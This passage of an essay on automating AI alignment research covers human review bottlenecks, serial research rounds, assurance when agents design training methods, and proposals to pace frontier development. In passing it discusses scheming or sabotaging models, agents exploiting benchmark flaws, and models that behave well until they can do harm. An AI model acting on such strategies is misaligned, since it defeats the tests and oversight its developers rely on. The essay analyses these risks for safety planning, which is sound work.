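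Amdahl's law explains why companies may not stop there. Imagine a process with ten stages of one day each. Fully automating the first stage shortens the process from ten days to nine, but once eight stages are automated, automating the ninth shortens it from two days to one and doubles the pace. The speedup from removing people therefore grows as fewer human stages remain, and in alignment research the last of those stages are likely to be the ones that catch mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. This matters less than the figure suggests, since one person can run many sessions and a waiting session wastes little, but a manager in a hurry would look there first for time to save.

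They also report that companies expect AI to develop its own successors without people by 2027 or 2028. In a November 2026 essay, however, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention and understanding. OpenAI has also warned that people could become unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

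Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that the companies reject a full handover without offering anything better. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that is less bad than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI. This criticism of the companies is fair for the long-term plan, but it applies less to the next year or two, when people could make the deciding judgements themselves and leave the rest to agents, if the judgements don't take too long.

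### A few months to do most of the work

The most optimistic version of the plan assumes that AI capable enough to be dangerous will also be capable enough to do a great deal of alignment research, so the supply of research would grow along with the need for it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, the position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this the "big" claim about automated alignment. According to the paper, some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

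People often call that period crunch time. The introduction to *It's Crunch Time*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, says it has arguably begun, partly because AI was already starting to meet Cotra's forecasts for 2026 within the first couple of months of the year. If so, anyone who was saving their effort for crunch time may already have missed some of it. The plan also needs companies to move huge amounts of AI labour from capabilities to safety just when capabilities research is most valuable, and they have not committed to moving any particular fraction of that labour.

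According to the position paper, institutions are the main limit, so a company that gets a much better model without changing the organisation around it will not get much more useful alignment research.

Several events fit this. OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked chips because of a management decision. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, research that needed the model slowed, and smarter agents would not have helped. Outside evaluators can read a company's evidence only if the company agrees to share it. But these are single cases, and institutions sometimes change fast. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities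 leads.

If intelligence is the bottleneck, sound alignment results should become more frequent soon after each new model arrives. If institutions are the bottleneck, sound results should become more frequent after a change in staffing, access or the rules for approving experiments, whichever model the agents run on. A company could check which pattern its own records show, provided it counts results that later held up rather than papers.

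### Six rounds in nine months

If one round of experiment, verification and review takes six weeks however fast the AI works, there is time for four full successive rounds in six months, six in nine months and eight in twelve. The six-week figure is invented, but plausible if people read the important results.

Adding more agents can't increase the number of rounds beyond six, but it can make each round more likely to succeed. Suppose the solution requires several discoveries, each depending on the previous one, and any single attempt at the next discovery has a 20% chance of working. With ten independent attempts in parallel, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The table gives the chance of finishing within six rounds.

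| Discoveries needed in sequence | 1 attempt per round | 10 attempts per round | 100 attempts per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 51% | Almost 100% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parallel work is very valuable in the middle rows. If a project needs four discoveries, going from one attempt to ten takes it from hopeless to likely to succeed, but if it needs seven, no number of agents is enough.

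The table makes two assumptions that favour the agents. The first is that attempts fail independently, although copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. The second is that people recognise the attempt that worked. If they have time to judge only ten attempts per round, a hundred attempts are worth little more than ten, unless a method that takes less of their time can pick out the best ones beforehand.

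Shortening each round helps in cases where adding agents doesn't. If experiments, verification and review take two weeks each, halving the review time allows seven rounds instead of six in the same period. Making the experiments instant allows nine.

A team could also fit in 17 rounds by starting each one as soon as it has experimental results from the last, without waiting for anyone to check them. If a check then fails, the two rounds begun in the meantime may be worthless. That risk is reasonable if most results hold up, and researchers already take it when they build on preprints. It is a bad risk if the checks rarely find the errors that matter, because all 17 rounds could then depend on the same undetected error.

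This arithmetic also affects what people should do before the critical period. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* disputes the claim that most work done today is marginal because AI will soon do far more of it. The claim is true if AI's work is simply added to what people have done. If people produce 10 units of research and AI later adds 1,000, the first 10 hardly matter. But if AI multiplies what people already know by 100, producing 20 units now instead of 10 would double the final total.

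Serial steps make early work more like the second case, because the six rounds don't have to include discoveries that were made beforehand. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* adds that researchers in the final period will know more about the systems they study but will work under severe time pressure, because a competitor may deploy first. They will be tempted to cut the six weeks to three by checking less.

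### Who provides the assurance?

When an agent invents a training method, and the models that come out of it pass every honesty test, it is natural to think that nobody needs to know how the method works. *Automation collapse*, an essay from the safety cases team at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this saves less work than it seems to. It compares three arrangements:

- People design the overall method and AI fills in details, for instance by describing what thousands of parts inside a model do.
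- AI designs the method, and people judge it only by the results of tests.
- AI designs the method, and people check its reasoning as well as the results.

The essay claims that the second arrangement amounts to the first. To rely on tests alone, people need a good reason to believe that an unsafe model would fail them, even after an agent has searched hard for something that passes. That reason has to cover the agent, its environment, the tests and the models the agent trains. People who have such a reason have in effect designed a safe way to train AI themselves, with the agent filling in the details. Otherwise, they have to read the agent's reasoning, which is the third arrangement.

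Chen and colleagues' experiment on ten known faults used the second arrangement. The agents tested about 150 methods for each fault, but concluding from a low deception score that a model is honest would require the same argument whether an agent or a person wrote the method.

Agents can still save a lot of work. One argument about a set of tests can cover every method the tests are used on, so the work of assurance need not grow with the number of methods. This holds as long as the agents don't search much harder than the argument allows for. A benchmark that is reliable for 150 methods may not be reliable for 150,000, because a larger search is more likely to find a method that passes by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark.

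One reader of the essay reasonably asked how people gain confidence even in the first arrangement, where AI supplies the details, and why the third would not collapse too. Another restated the argument more simply, saying that however people obtain a model, they need a reason to think their observations show it is safe. In this form, the problem isn't specific to automation, although automation makes the reason harder to give.

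The essay recommends automating no more of the research than necessary. For example, developers might want an autonomous agent to design traps that tempt another model into misbehaving. If they already believe that such traps exist for any unsafe model and that AI can find them, they could instead train one model just to rewrite situations until the other misbehaves. That setup is easier for people to analyse and can use weaker models, which are less likely to be scheming. But nobody knows how often a simpler version will be good enough.

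### Alignment and capabilities side by side

Capabilities research has bottlenecks too, and they matter here because the pace of capabilities research determines how much time there is for alignment research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews with AI researchers, and data in five. Two participants thought AI can already produce plenty of ideas, so the hard part is telling good ones from bad ones.

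| Limit | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Often severe | Usually milder, except where work needs large models |
| Training runs that take months | Slow it | Slow it when the question is about a finished model |
| Telling good ideas from bad | A benchmark often settles it | People have to judge what a proxy shows |
| Losing access to the newest model | Researchers can often switch to another | Researchers may need that particular model |
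| Dangerous final test | Rare | Common for the most powerful systems |

Limits that slow both capabilities and alignment research are less worrying than limits that slow alignment research alone, because they also delay dangerous capabilities. Suppose that, without AI speeding up research, a dangerous level of capability and the alignment research needed to deal with it are both 24 months away. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, that level arrives in 12 months. If it speeds up alignment research by a factor of only 1.5, the safety work takes 16 months and arrives four months late. With a factor of 1.2, it takes 20 months and arrives eight months late. But if long training runs held both kinds of research to a factor of 1.2, both would take 20 months and the safety work would be ready in time.

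Nobody has measured these factors for alignment research. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that progress in alignment and progress in capabilities have no common unit, and that what matters is whether people have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time AI reaches it.

Automation could benefit alignment research more than capabilities research, partly because alignment research often needs fewer chips. A very good solution might also work for every later system, so researchers would have to find it only once, whereas capabilities researchers always need another improvement. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix some faults, such as a model obeying instructions hidden in a web page. But those reasons are strongest for faults that customers notice, and a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm would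 not drive customers away before then.

### Buying time

If alignment research will be late, one option is to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for doing this so that work on preventing risks could keep up. A November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It also proposed making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

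Besides creating a delay, the waiting period could give alignment researchers better agents than their capabilities colleagues for two or three months. It restricts only capabilities research, so alignment researchers could presumably use the new model straight away. But they would then be relying on a model that people had barely tested, which is risky if the model might sabotage their work.

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve alignment and protect the models from theft. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

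The delays look smaller in forecasts. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) put the delays into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
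| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week training delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The total delay can exceed the wait because the wait repeats for each new model. The delay is still modest because researchers keep using the last approved model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses agree fairly well, but this is not independent confirmation because they use the same underlying model. Lifland, who works for the AI Futures Project, also thinks the estimate for the training delay is a little too low.

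A 60-day wait is long enough for one six-week round of alignment research on the new model and a 90-day wait for two, but a 14-day wait is too short for even one. The overall delay of 126 days matters more. If all of it fell within the nine-month window, there would be time for nine rounds instead of six, which could be enough for a problem with seven successive steps. In the example with late safety work, 126 days would just about close the four-month gap but only half of the eight-month gap.

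*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model and use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, partly because some faults of more capable models take longer to appear. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

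Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and a serious attempt at an international agreement. If each round of research takes six weeks, a year or two allows 8 to 17 rounds and five years allows 43. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many successive discoveries alignment still needs, which neither of them can know.

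Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would probably be a mistake because AI progress might later resume from a worse position. Leicht is more open to choosing the pace of progress, but notes that nobody has settled what that means in practice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should set its own pace, given that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A voluntary delay depends on the company that would lose money from it. That is a good reason to have someone else make the decision, but not a reason to think the delay would be useless.

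### What a plan could do now

Each possible bottleneck suggests something to do before the critical period. The costs in the table are rough estimates based on $2.50 an hour for one chip and $150 an hour for a researcher, the rate Chen and colleagues paid.

| Possible bottleneck | What a plan could do now | What it would cost | Who might object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | Reserve chips and access to the newest models for alignment research | About $370 million a year for 1% of OpenAI's chips in 2025 | Davidson, who expects good researchers to get by with fewer chips |
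| Verification | Hide errors in AI-written research and see who finds them | $180,000 for 30 researchers working 40 hours each | Leike, who expects people to go on judging the important results well |
| Review | Decide in advance which results people must approve before a release | Later releases, and less secrecy if outsiders take part | Managers who point to software teams that reviewed less without visible harm |
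| Comprehension | Test whether people can predict the results of new experiments | $30,000 for 20 people working 10 hours each, plus the experiments | Anyone content to rely on a long record of good behaviour |
| Choice of questions | Support senior researchers who can make vague worries testable | Less money for programmers | Anthropic's team, which thinks that many cheap attempts might replace taste |
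| Time | Make companies wait before using new models to build the next | Part of a company's lead | Lifland, who thinks a few months far too little |

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is quickly automating the technical work, while people still have to turn vague worries into precise problems and decide which ones matter. Africa considers this unlikely to change within 18 months of March 2026 and concludes that funders should stop paying for extra programming capacity. The failures of agents given only a research question support Africa's view, but those agents also struggled with technical work. A funder who cut all technical posts now would be assuming that the next models will not have that problem.

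Together, the tests of verification and comprehension would cost only about $210,000, excluding the experiments, or roughly what 1% of OpenAI's chips cost for five hours. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* argues that early successes could leave little margin for error if automated research suddenly stopped working, and asks how anyone would notice. One measure would be the share of hidden errors that reviewers find. If they found 80% in work by this year's agents and 50% in work by next year's, a company would know that its reviewers were falling behind. It would need to run the test before the critical period and repeat it with each new model, and someone would have to decide beforehand at what score people should stop relying on the agents' results.
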